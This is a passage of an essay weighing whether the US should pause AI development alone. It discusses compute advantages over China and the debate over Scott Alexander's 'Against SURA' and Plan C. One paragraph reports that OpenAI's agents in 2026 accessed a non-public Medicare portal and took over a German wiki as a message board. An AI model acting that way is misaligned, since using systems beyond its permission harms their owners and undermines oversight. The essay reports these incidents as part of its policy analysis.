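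A country that normally moves faster can slow to its rival's speed and keep its lead. On these figures, the American company could drop to about 53 percent of its full speed and still match the Chinese one. Progress that would have taken 18 months would take about 34. That adds 16 months, much more than the six that a six-month lead would allow if both countries were equally fast, but less than the many years Lifland wants. If dangerous AI were eight years away instead, the same slowdown would add about seven years, and Lifland's case for needing an agreement with China would be much weaker.

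Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not slow a company down overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour. A more careful company might have avoided these setbacks. Parrack's suggestion is plausible for a small slowdown, but a company that cut capabilities research to 15 percent of its computing power would lose much more time than it saved.

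Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack imagines that China spends half its computing power on research and one American company spends the same amount. If China has one unit in total and the United States has nine, China has half a unit left for using its AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If five American companies each matched China's research, the United States would still have 13 times as much.

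He raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China could pool its computing power while American companies stay separate. If the Chinese company in his comparison had a quarter of China's supply, a pooled Chinese project would have four times as much, slightly more than the leading American company. America's advantage would then depend on whether its companies could pool their computing power too.

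Export controls could also fail. If the Chinese company tripled its computing power while the American one added none, the American edge would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, leaving the American company little room to slow down. The remaining danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. That would be hard to reverse once AI was doing most of the research, because the country with the better models would also be improving them faster.

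All three objections are reasons to watch China closely and deny it chips, but they are also reasons to want an agreement, since inspectors would give the United States a better idea of what China was doing. Parrack makes a good case for a compute cap without an agreement, but not for a long pause without one.

### Should anyone stop alone?

There was a similar argument in the autumn over whether companies should stop by themselves. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, supports a global pause as his first choice but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* against the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", without planning for what to do if the race continues.

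Alexander's fallback is what he calls Plan C, a broad category that includes AI Futures' Plan B. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment most seriously build as long a lead as they can. Just before superintelligence, they agree to pause together and use the lead for alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. They then release their system just before a less careful competitor would overtake them. Alexander argues that if the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead left to use.

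Whether he is right depends heavily on how dangerous Plan C is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, and humanity's chance of survival is 90 percent with a pause and 50 percent under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 54 percent. If stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but cuts the chance of survival under Plan C by a tenth, to 45 percent, the overall chance falls to about 52 percent. But if the chance of survival under Plan C starts at only 10 percent and falls to 9, the overall chance rises from 18 to about 21 percent. So even on Alexander's reasoning, someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race should want companies to stop.

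Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, concedes that many of the good outcomes would probably come through something like Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is very unsure how hard alignment would be in those conditions. But he doubts that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C, and he expects reasonable calls to help it.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving also rejects Alexander's view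 that it would be easier for companies to promise to pause if others do, because keeping such a promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors, which companies rarely do.

Irving argues persuasively that a company that pauses for a limited time risks only that time, not its whole future. But ambiguous evidence is a problem for his proposal too, since the company has to decide whether others have also paused. A fixed end date would make this easier. The lost time would still matter to Anthropic, whose lead over its competitors is rarely more than a few months.

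Lifland's proposal applies much the same idea to a whole country. The United States would stop first, wait to see whether China will negotiate, and resume if it won't. Alexander's main complaint, that people who call for stopping have no plan if the race continues, doesn't apply to AI Futures, because it has Plan B. But the pause could still use up the lead that Plan B would need.

Plan C could also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the plan amounts to racing. Anybody who is sure of being on the right side, including people in China, can use the same reasoning to justify getting ahead. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he wants a mutual pause that includes governments, and only after that a pause among the most careful companies.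 Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. Buterin's point still matters for the talks Lifland wants, because if American companies planned to build the largest lead they could before slowing down, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that the United States wanted to stop.

### Could AI development restart after a pause?

Some people fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment and cheaper computing drive AI progress. Computing gets cheaper gradually, but investment depends on momentum, so if a pause frightened investors, the money would disappear and be very hard to bring back. The post treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive today would die of ordinary causes.

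KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it would to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

A long pause might lead to a slow restart, which AI Futures would probably welcome, but it seems unlikely to end AI development permanently. Investors could well be scared off, particularly if the pause had no end date. But AI Futures would let companies keep selling their existing models, so they would keep their customers, their chips and much of their revenue. Cheaper computing would also make it easier to start again. If its price halved every two years, a training run would cost about 1/32 as much after ten years.
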